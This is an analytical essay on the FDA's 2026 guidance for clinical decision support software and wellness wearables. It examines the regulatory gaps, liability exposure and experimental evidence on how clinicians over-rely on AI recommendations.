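Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says* covered Barbara Evans's petition against the 2022 guidance, which argued that the guidance restricted free speech. An objection to the FDA's interpretation of Criterion 3 still applies after the 2026 revision, because the agency has only promised not to act on that interpretation in certain cases.

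*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an academic article on liability for misdiagnosis, suggests that the exemption is narrower in law than the firms assume. It argues that large language models can't meet Criterion 4, which requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The real basis is a calculation of probabilities inside the model, which no clinician can usefully inspect. Any explanation the model gives afterwards is another output, not a record of how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented, or genuine but fail to support the claim.

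On that argument, such software remains a regulated device whatever the FDA does about single recommendations. But the FDA asks for less than the article's test requires, so a developer could satisfy the agency and still fail the test. The agency recommends a summary of the developer's general approach and gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example of what the summary might name.

### Questions the FDA left open

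The FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when "only one option is clinically appropriate", but it does not define that phrase. Danzis and Dworkin note that developers don't know how to establish this or how closely the agency will check their judgement. They write of guidelines that point to a "single optimal path", but an option can be the best without being the only appropriate one. One of the FDA's own examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, yet guidelines for common infections often list several acceptable drugs. Either the FDA means "best for this patient", or it is assuming an unusual patient in its example.

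It is also unclear whether the test applies to the product or to each patient. A program that always names one drug may be right for most patients and wrong for some. In the FDA's example, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), diagnostic software may show one diagnosis or several "depending on the clinical context". That suggests the developer should judge case by case, and that a program unable to show a second option has a weaker case for meeting the test.

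The boundary between a long-term prediction and an urgent one is just as uncertain. Covington points out that the FDA did not define "time critical" in 2022 or in 2026. Cooley gives a response needed within 24 hours as an example of what the FDA still regulates, but in the FDA's cardiovascular example, 24 hours is the period in which the event might happen, which can differ from the time the clinician has to respond. The FDA accepts software that predicts death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, provided it is used for planning beforehand. The same prediction could influence a surgeon who has only hours to accept or refuse donor lungs. If the FDA goes by the stated purpose, developers have some control over whether their software is regulated.

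Gonzalez and Newberger found the text on wearables inconsistent because it allows validated clinical values but bars clinical thresholds. They also called the separate wellness range a novel idea. A product may suggest seeing a professional when a reading falls outside that range.

The rules on values and thresholds are awkward but compatible. A wristband can report a blood pressure of 142/91 but not the level at which doctors diagnose hypertension. The wellness range is a harder problem, because a company needs some cut-off to decide when to send a notification. Gonzalez and Newberger expected companies to have to invent their own cut-offs, which might differ between similar products. FDA officials eased this difficulty at their February town hall by letting a product use a clinical threshold to trigger notifications without displaying it.

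The two lawyers also foresaw that people would be confused if a product suggested seeking medical advice without saying why, and that solution may add to the confusion. Loeb & Loeb asked how useful a wellness product could be if it cannot call a reading high or low. The officials allowed "high" but not "abnormal". The difference is small, because a user who learns that her heart rate was high and that a doctor might help will probably conclude that something could be wrong.

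Ropes & Gray says the FDA does not explain which values "mimic" clinical ones. In *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, ArentFox Schiff considers the standard of validation an open question.

Even so, the new text settles an older doubt about heart rate monitors. Gonzalez and Newberger recall that large companies such as Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold unregulated monitors on a legal basis that was "always a little hazy". When smaller, more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products, it told them the products were devices. Both groups can now rely on the same text.

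### Why enforcement discretion matters

Software that benefits from the new policy on single recommendations is still legally a device, as Greenberg Traurig stresses in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* and Medmarc explains. Some firms told their clients otherwise. Cooley writes that such software "can be considered non-device CDS" (clinical decision support). Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* also classifies the cardiovascular example as non-device CDS, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists examples that "could satisfy Criterion 3".

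The mistake matters to anyone planning to sell a product for ten years. The health secretary needs a formal finding of likely serious harm to override the statutory exclusion for a particular function. The FDA can end enforcement discretion just by publishing another document, and it has shown that it will change policy without consulting anyone. If it did end enforcement discretion, products already on the market would need authorisation. Their makers could not hold the FDA to its earlier position, because the guidance "does not establish any rights for any person".

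Danzis and Dworkin advise companies to consider how durable the policy will be "across administrations". They have reason to, because the FDA formally rejected the Clinical Decision Support Coalition's petition in January 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green, and a year later loosened some of the positions it had just defended. The agency may have chosen enforcement discretion because reinterpreting the statute would have come close to admitting that the petitioners had been right about the law, although this is a guess.

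The statutory exclusion is not perfectly secure either, since the FDA can read the criteria more strictly, as it did in 2022. Covington attributes the FDA's earlier insistence on a list of options partly to Congress's use of the plural "recommendations". Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so a developer might persuade a court that a single recommendation meets Criterion 3. But a developer has little reason to pay for that lawsuit while the FDA is leaving its product alone.

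Makary's speech in Las Vegas raised the possibility of still more leniency, with even less formal backing. Ropes & Gray reports that he described an AI tool that helps doctors with colonoscopy images and said that "we're not going to stop you from using it". Under the guidance published the same day, however, software that analyses medical images fails Criterion 1 and remains under FDA oversight. The firm thought his remarks might show where the agency would concentrate its enforcement, but Makary left office four months later.

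### The missing comment period

The FDA's regulations divide guidance into two levels. Level 1 includes significant changes in interpretation or policy, and the FDA must invite comments before issuing it unless the agency decides that doing so is "not feasible or appropriate". Level 2 covers existing practice and minor changes, and the agency may publish it before taking comments.

Arnold & Porter infers that the FDA treated the January documents as Level 2. The firm thinks they belong in Level 1, given their scale and Makary's own description of them, and it found no sign that the agency had decided prior comment was unfeasible. Opponents might therefore challenge the documents under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make policy. Arnold & Porter also suggests that the FDA may have skipped consultation because the documents do not change much. That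 would make the agency's procedure easier to defend but its publicity harder to defend.

Epstein Becker Green agrees that opponents could use the lack of a comment period against the 2026 guidance, which the FDA issued without first publishing a draft. The firm represented the coalition that petitioned against the 2022 guidance, partly on the ground that it differed materially from the draft the public had commented on.

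No known lawsuit has tested the argument, and one would face obstacles. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. A challenger would have to show that the January documents go beyond that kind of decision and that the documents injured it. Showing injury might be easier for a company that had paid for FDA clearance than for a patient.

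In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring after sale. If it had asked for views before publishing the January changes, it might have learned that lawyers could not tell what "clinically appropriate" meant.

### What the exemption does to lawsuits

The FDA controls which devices companies may sell, but injured patients seek compensation mainly under state law, so an exemption from FDA review does not protect anyone from being sued. In *What the New FDA Guidance Means for Digital Health Tools*, the insurer The Hartford warns wellness technology companies not to assume that exempt products carry less risk, because companies can still be liable if a product's stated purpose, design and actual use don't match.

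The exemption can deprive a company of a defence against injury claims. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal requirements for it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks most injury claims about devices that have been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device that the FDA had found equivalent to an older one, because that process did not impose safety requirements specific to the device.

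| Legal status of the software | FDA review before sale | Does federal device law block patients' state claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-device CDS | None | No, because the software is not a device |
| Device under enforcement discretion | None | Probably not, because no FDA review has set requirements for it |
| Device cleared as equivalent to an earlier one | Comparison with the earlier device | Usually not |
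| Device with premarket approval | Full review of safety and effectiveness | Mostly yes |

A developer might argue that the FDA's decision not to regulate its software should override state law. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), letting a family sue an engine maker even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on boats. Since most regulated software is cleared rather than approved, few CDS developers give up a strong defence by avoiding review, though they do lose the chance to tell a jury that the FDA examined the product.

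A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must generally show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably careful doctor, and that this caused the injury. Whether the FDA reviewed the software does not settle either point. Makary told his Las Vegas audience that "the doctor is ultimately responsible", according to Ropes & Gray. That fairly describes what Criterion 4 assumes, but it isn't a rule of liability, because a court can hold several parties responsible for the same injury.

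Doctors have objected to carrying the risk. In October 2026 provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Later that month the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the software (Muoio 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (summarised in Vaidya 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

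By mid-November doctors were seeking a liability shield against AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA represents doctors, and its framework is not law. But its point about control is sound for software that no regulator has examined, because the doctor has even less independent evidence to rely on.

**Product liability.** Patients can also sue the developer for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". This matters because some states let people recover for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Even where software doesn't count as a product, a patient can usually claim negligence. Developers of clinical software often argue that they had to warn the doctor, a trained intermediary, not the patient. Makers of consumer wearables usually have no such intermediary.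 Arnold & Porter expects product malfunctions and misinterpreted results to remain key liability issues whether or not the FDA has a pathway for the product.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and state attorneys general can do so under state law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software that summarises hospital patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the software made errors. The state relied on its law against deceptive trade practices, so it did not need to show that the software was a medical device.

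Ropes & Gray recommends that makers of wellness products keep documented validation of any measurement that may also have clinical uses, partly as protection against such claims. The FDA lets a company keep its validation results private, but a court can order it to produce them. Arnold & Porter predicts that companies with FDA clearance will watch for newcomers that make similar claims without it, and federal law lets one business sue another for false advertising.

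States license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, and the January guidances do not change those powers. A Texas law in force since September 2025, for example, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell their patients about it. Regulating a product is becoming harder to distinguish from regulating medical practice. By August 2026, legal experts were questioning the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

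### A wrong antibiotic

Suppose a family doctor sees a woman with a bladder infection who takes spironolactone for heart failure. The doctor uses software like that in the FDA's antibiotic example, which uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to make a recommendation. It recommends only trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level when taken with spironolactone. The woman's record lists her medication, but the software does not read the list, and its labelling discloses this. The doctor accepts the recommendation without checking, and four days later the woman is in intensive care with an abnormal heart rhythm.

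The woman's claim against the doctor is strong. The interaction is well known, the information was in the record and the doctor had time to check it. The software's exemption makes the doctor's position more awkward because it is based on the assumption that clinicians can review the recommendation and do not rely primarily on it. Her lawyer will surely mention the FDA's Criterion 4 guidance, although the FDA wrote it for developers and not as a standard of medical care.

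The developer has to explain why it designed a program that recommends a single drug without checking what else the patient takes, which is harder than answering whether it warned the doctor. It can reply that the FDA's example uses the same three kinds of information. It can also blame the doctor for not checking, but a court may find both at fault. Federal device law is unlikely to block the claim, because the FDA never reviewed the software.

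The woman's lawyer could also argue that the exemption never applied. Another antibiotic was safer for her, so there was more than one option, and the one the software chose was not appropriate. The FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". If the lawyer is right, the developer was selling an unauthorised medical device. This may not help her much, because only the government can enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Some state courts accept a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, but others would treat such a claim as an attempt to enforce the federal statute privately.

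The clinic that bought the software may be liable too, as the doctor's employer or because it failed to connect the program to its medication records. Who finally pays may depend on its contract with the vendor. Some vendors require customers to indemnify them, or cover their losses, if a patient sues, so the clinic could end up paying for harm caused by a design it had no part in. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses.

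Suppose instead that the software does read the medication list but, because of a programming fault, ignores spironolactone and shows the message "no interactions found". A careful doctor might still catch the problem from memory, but the case against the developer would be much stronger because the software gave no sign of the error. If the developer had advertised that the software checks for interactions, a state attorney general could also pursue it for deception. The FDA might not hear about any of this, because its promise not to enforce device requirements extends to the duty to report injuries.

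## Can clinicians be relied on to check a software recommendation?

Criterion 4 depends on the assumption that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation, and has time to look, will judge it independently. The doctor in the antibiotic example had the information and the time but accepted the recommendation anyway. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which is in the same federal department as the FDA, warns that human review of AI output works only if people review it effectively and consistently, "an assumption that does not always hold true".

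### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent and imperfect automated guidance impaired their decisions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about.

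A clinician who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, the mistake led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

An error of omission happens when a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, one program the FDA lists as non-device clinical decision support flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. A doctor who is used to the flag may stop checking the potassium level. If the program then misses a low value, the doctor sees no warning.

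Criterion 4 is better suited to errors of commission, because a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation only if the software makes one. The FDA recommends that software alert users to missing or corrupted data. That would help if the potassium result never reached the program, but not if the program had the result and failed to flag it. The experiments described below have the same limitation, because they test how doctors respond to advice and not what they overlook when the software gives none.

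### A footnote from 2004

The FDA still treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, but no longer as a reason to regulate all software that gives a single recommendation. In both 2022 and 2026, its only source on automation bias was the 2004 paper by Cummings.

Cooley considers this a poor basis for policy. The firm points out that the paper came from an aeronautics institute and predates widespread smartphone use, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. Cooley is right about the citation, although it calls the paper a journal article and the FDA's footnote lists it as a conference paper. But the FDA could have cited much more. For example, a 2012 systematic review centred on clinical decision support documented how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it.

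The criticism is stronger on urgency. Doctors in the recent experiments mostly had plenty of time, with 75 minutes for six cases in one trial and no time limit in another. These experiments can show that doctors over-rely on software even when they aren't rushed, but not how much worse the problem gets when a decision is urgent. For evidence on that, the FDA still depends on older research about mental workload.

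Soon after the 2022 guidance came out, the law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that Congress can't have regarded automation bias as disqualifying, because all CDS involves automation. But Congress itself wrote into Criterion 4 that clinicians should not rely primarily on the software, which weakens the argument. Sidley also argued that adding unlikely options to a list might do more harm than good, and researchers have since begun to test this.

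### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

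| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because no real product was involved. Software that reads mammograms also does not meet Criterion 1, so the FDA regulates it under either version of the guidance.

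A trial in Pakistan comes closer to testing the kind of software at issue, because it used written cases and a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave each physician six cases to diagnose, along with ChatGPT-4o recommendations that the physician was free to ignore. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

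Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were accurate in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed-advice group.

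The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice did not affect the other three, the loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

However, the trial had no group working without AI, so its result combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Other research suggests that at least some of the effect is harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Correct advice made an accurate decision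 ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, because the probability could rise tenfold only if they were right no more than a tenth of the time unaided.

Wrong advice had a smaller effect in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result. The researchers did not plant errors or design the model to mislead, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

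### Do explanations help?

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad recommendations. They showed clinicians patient vignettes with predictions from an AI model, some of which were systematically biased. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions, the biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of how the model reached them did not eliminate the effect.

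Visual explanations usually highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, but a doctor may not be able to judge from them whether the model's conclusion is right. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent unaided to 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction. Adding a highlighted image raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

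The FDA has something more like text in mind, such as the guidelines and studies behind a recommendation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came close to testing that. They built a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the tool's answer and its sources. Before deciding whether to change their own answer, they had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support the tool's answer, a check that few doctors in a busy clinic would make so carefully.

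Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The sources helped physicians decide when to change their minds. When the tool was right and physicians had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time after judging that at least one source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time otherwise.

The sources also made some wrong answers more convincing. When the physician had been right and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the tool's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably tell the difference.

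The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive or unsupportive sources at random, so physicians may have found a source convincing because the question was hard. The result is still a problem for Criterion 4, because these physicians reviewed the basis of the recommendation and many were misled by it.

Explanations that set out a line of reasoning have shown better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that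 saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Some of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 cases with reasoning and in 15 without it. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But their lead over those shown only a diagnosis was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience.

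The radiologists also probably were not checking the reasoning in the way Criterion 4 describes. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, they agreed with it in 91 per cent of cases where its reasoning was sound and 94 per cent where its reasoning was faulty. Either they already knew the answer or the faults did not bother them. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that mistakes in the diagnosis influenced the radiologists more than mistakes in the explanation.

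### One recommendation or several?

Two experiments have compared a single answer with a list when some of the advice is wrong. Neither supports the 2022 guidance's preference for lists.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists shown a ranked list of five diagnoses were the most likely to be misled. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation given with it was correct. Radiologists shown a single wrong diagnosis followed it in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

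GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in both formats, which weakens that comparison. Its single diagnosis was wrong in 5 cases and the first item on its list in 7, so some of the difference may be due to the cases themselves. The two groups' overall accuracy differed by only 2.5 points, and neither group did significantly better than radiologists working alone. The list did not protect radiologists from GPT-4's mistakes, but the evidence that it made them do worse is weaker.

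*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which examined treatment decisions by 228 American critical care physicians. Each chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for four to six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers deliberately picked complicated patients, for whom their AI system often gave poor advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

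| What the physicians saw | Chose a treatment the panel rated best |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. They also did better than physicians given options to consider and unaided physicians, but those differences could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in these figures that a single recommendation did more harm than a list.

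If physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have chosen a best-rated treatment in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. They did much better because they often adjusted a poor recommendation, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. Several wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

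However, they still showed automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. When the AI gave a list, the proportion choosing a treatment it had mentioned rose by 23 percentage points instead of 19.

A third trial also suggests that lists can be persuasive. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, presented 402 American doctors with two patients and an existing plan for each. In one scenario, a patient with back pain wanted more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When doctors saw one alternative, 30.5 per cent switched, compared with 56.4 per cent when they saw two or more. Across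 both scenarios, the figures were 44.0 and 62.1 per cent.

Every option in that trial was medically reasonable, so the trial can't show whether a list helps doctors reject bad advice. It shows that the number of options can influence a decision even when the added options are much the same as the first. An older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite: doctors were more likely to keep the existing plan when they had two alternatives instead of one. The effect of a list may therefore depend heavily on which options it contains.

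None of these trials tests the FDA's new policy directly. Spitzer and colleagues used scans, which fail Criterion 1. Sivaraman and colleagues studied intensive care, where decisions are usually too urgent for Criterion 4, and the panel rated up to four treatments equally good for some patients. The FDA, however, tolerates a single recommendation when a patient has only one appropriate option. No known experiment has compared a single answer with a list under that condition.

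The FDA's change of position on single recommendations is still easier to defend in December 2026 than it was in January. Sidley's worry about padding a list with unlikely options now has some experimental support. But both experiments that included wrong advice appeared after the guidance, and the FDA cited no research of its own when it abandoned its earlier argument.

### Errors prevented and errors caused

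Doctors also make mistakes without software. Spitzer and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million Americans a year. The unaided physicians in the sepsis study chose a best-rated treatment less than half the time and picked nearly eight different treatments for the average patient. A tool that sometimes misleads doctors can still reduce total errors.

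In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians made 736 decisions before and after seeing the tool's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct decisions. Seventeen of the 23 new errors followed wrong advice from the tool. The study had no group that reconsidered without the tool, so physicians may have corrected some answers just by thinking again.

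Whether a tool corrects more errors than it introduces depends on how accurate the doctor and the tool are. Suppose that doctors behave roughly as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did, adopting the tool's answer 64 per cent of the time when it is right and they are wrong, and abandoning their own correct answer 35 per cent of the time when the tool is wrong. Suppose also that the tool is no more likely to fail on cases the doctors find hard than on other cases.

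In this example, doctors would get 700 of 1,000 decisions right on their own, and they use a tool that is right 88 per cent of the time. The tool is right in 264 of the 300 cases they would have got wrong, and they accept its answer in 169 of them. It is wrong in 84 of the 700 cases they would have got right, and they accept the wrong answer in 29 of them. They end up with 840 correct decisions instead of 700. The table compares this with a weaker tool and with stronger doctors.

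| Doctors right alone | Tool right | Errors corrected | New errors | Doctors right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 880 | 169 | 29 | 840 |
| 700 | 600 | 115 | 98 | 717 |
| 950 | 880 | 28 | 40 | 938 |

With the weaker tool, the doctors make almost as many new errors as they correct. The stronger doctors do worse with the good tool than without it, because they have few errors to correct and many right answers that they might wrongly change. To break even, they would have to give up their right answers no more than about 25 per cent of the time when the tool disagrees and is wrong. Specialists may manage that, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the others.

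The table also counts every error equally. A new error that leaves a cancer untreated matters more than several corrected errors about a mild rash, and the new errors harm different patients from those the corrections help.

Some researchers draw a more radical conclusion from doctors' errors, which is that supervision by doctors is itself a problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, whose median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians who could use it gained little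 from access to better answers than their own.

An August 2026 perspective essay in *JAMA* argued that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors using AI, Medical Economics reported. If so, a doctor's review could make care worse, and the case for Criterion 4 would be weaker for very accurate software. But review doesn't always make care worse. In the sepsis study, the AI's advice was worse than the physicians' own decisions, and the physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. Review is most valuable for the cases that software handles badly, which neither the developer nor the doctor may be able to identify in advance.

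More recent trials of doctors working with AI are somewhat more encouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also cites a review which found that clinicians did better on average on several diagnostic measures with language models than alone, although the size of the benefit varied and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

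Most of these experiments used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, which would improve the balance in the table. But doctors may not catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes, and they could catch a smaller share if they stop checking after a long run of good advice.

### Training and design

Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistan trial. The training may have reduced the bias, but the trial can't show this because every participant was trained. This result makes it less likely that a hospital can solve the problem with a short course, since few hospitals will give every doctor as much as 20 hours.

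Changing how software presents its advice may be more practical. Spitzer and colleagues' results favour showing step-by-step reasoning over giving a bare answer or a list. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct recommendation first, letting the doctor open further options, and marking cases where there is reason to expect problems. Chanda and colleagues propose that software warn the doctor when its search found only weak evidence, and show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. They also propose an explicit check before a doctor revises a decision. These last ideas are suggestions for future experiments and have not been proven to work as safeguards.

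Doctors could also commit to an answer before seeing the software's. That gives them something to compare the advice with, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped much less once doctors had formed a hypothesis. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which diagnostic performance improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they still gave up right answers when a wrong one appeared to have good sources.

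The FDA says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether their software meets Criterion 4. Developers could include deliberate errors in such a test, as the Pakistan trial did, and count how many the clinicians catch, though the FDA does not ask for this in its guidance.

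## What happens when AI recommendations reach clinics without FDA review?

Doctors have more errors to catch when clinical decision support (CDS) software makes more of them. If the software doesn't go through premarket review, no regulator checks how many errors it makes before hospitals start using it.

Most published objections to the CDS guidance concern AI recommendations reaching clinics without FDA review. They came more from individual doctors, researchers and journalists than from organisations. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns on drug and device safety, does not appear to have commented. The College of American Pathologists summarised the change for its members in *FDA publishes guidance on AI and clinical support software*, largely in the FDA's own terms.

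### Doctors' objections, and some support

Lazarus (2026), a physician who teaches psychiatry at Temple University, agreed with much of the FDA's change. In *FDA loosens AI oversight*, an article for other clinicians on the website KevinMD, he wrote that medicine often has a best answer when the evidence and the guidelines converge, and that the old policy discouraged software from giving it. He also thought that software that finds evidence, drafts documents and flags inconsistencies could relieve overworked doctors.

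He doubted the safeguard because a doctor short of time may not click through layers of explanation when the output looks reasonable, especially if the employer rewards speed. The experiments on over-reliance support this concern. He expected recommendations to acquire more authority than their evidence justifies, while the doctor remained responsible. He also worried about commercial pressure on developers, who decide for themselves when only one option is "clinically appropriate". A program that gives one confident answer is probably easier to sell than one that hedges, so developers have a reason to interpret the phrase broadly.

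Goodman and Morgan were more concerned with handovers, when one carer passes a patient's information to another. They cited an estimate that inadequate handovers cause roughly 80 per cent of adverse events. That figure is hard to believe, because many adverse events, such as unexpected drug reactions, involve no handover. But few clinicians would dispute that information gets lost in handovers, and AI will create more of them.

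Suppose a chatbot takes a patient's history before a visit and gives the doctor a summary. If it leaves out that the chest pain started on the stairs, the doctor cannot notice the omission. Goodman and Morgan also expect AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, to start suggesting diagnoses based on conversations that the doctor does not closely remember. Criterion 4 offers little protection in either case, because the error is in what the software does not display.

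Goodman and Morgan therefore want research on how much information software should give doctors, when, and in what form. A doctor given too little may miss a patient who needs help, while one given too much may overlook the important detail or order unnecessary tests. The experiments comparing single answers with lists have since begun to address one of these questions, but the researchers gave doctors accurate patient descriptions and did not test incomplete summaries.

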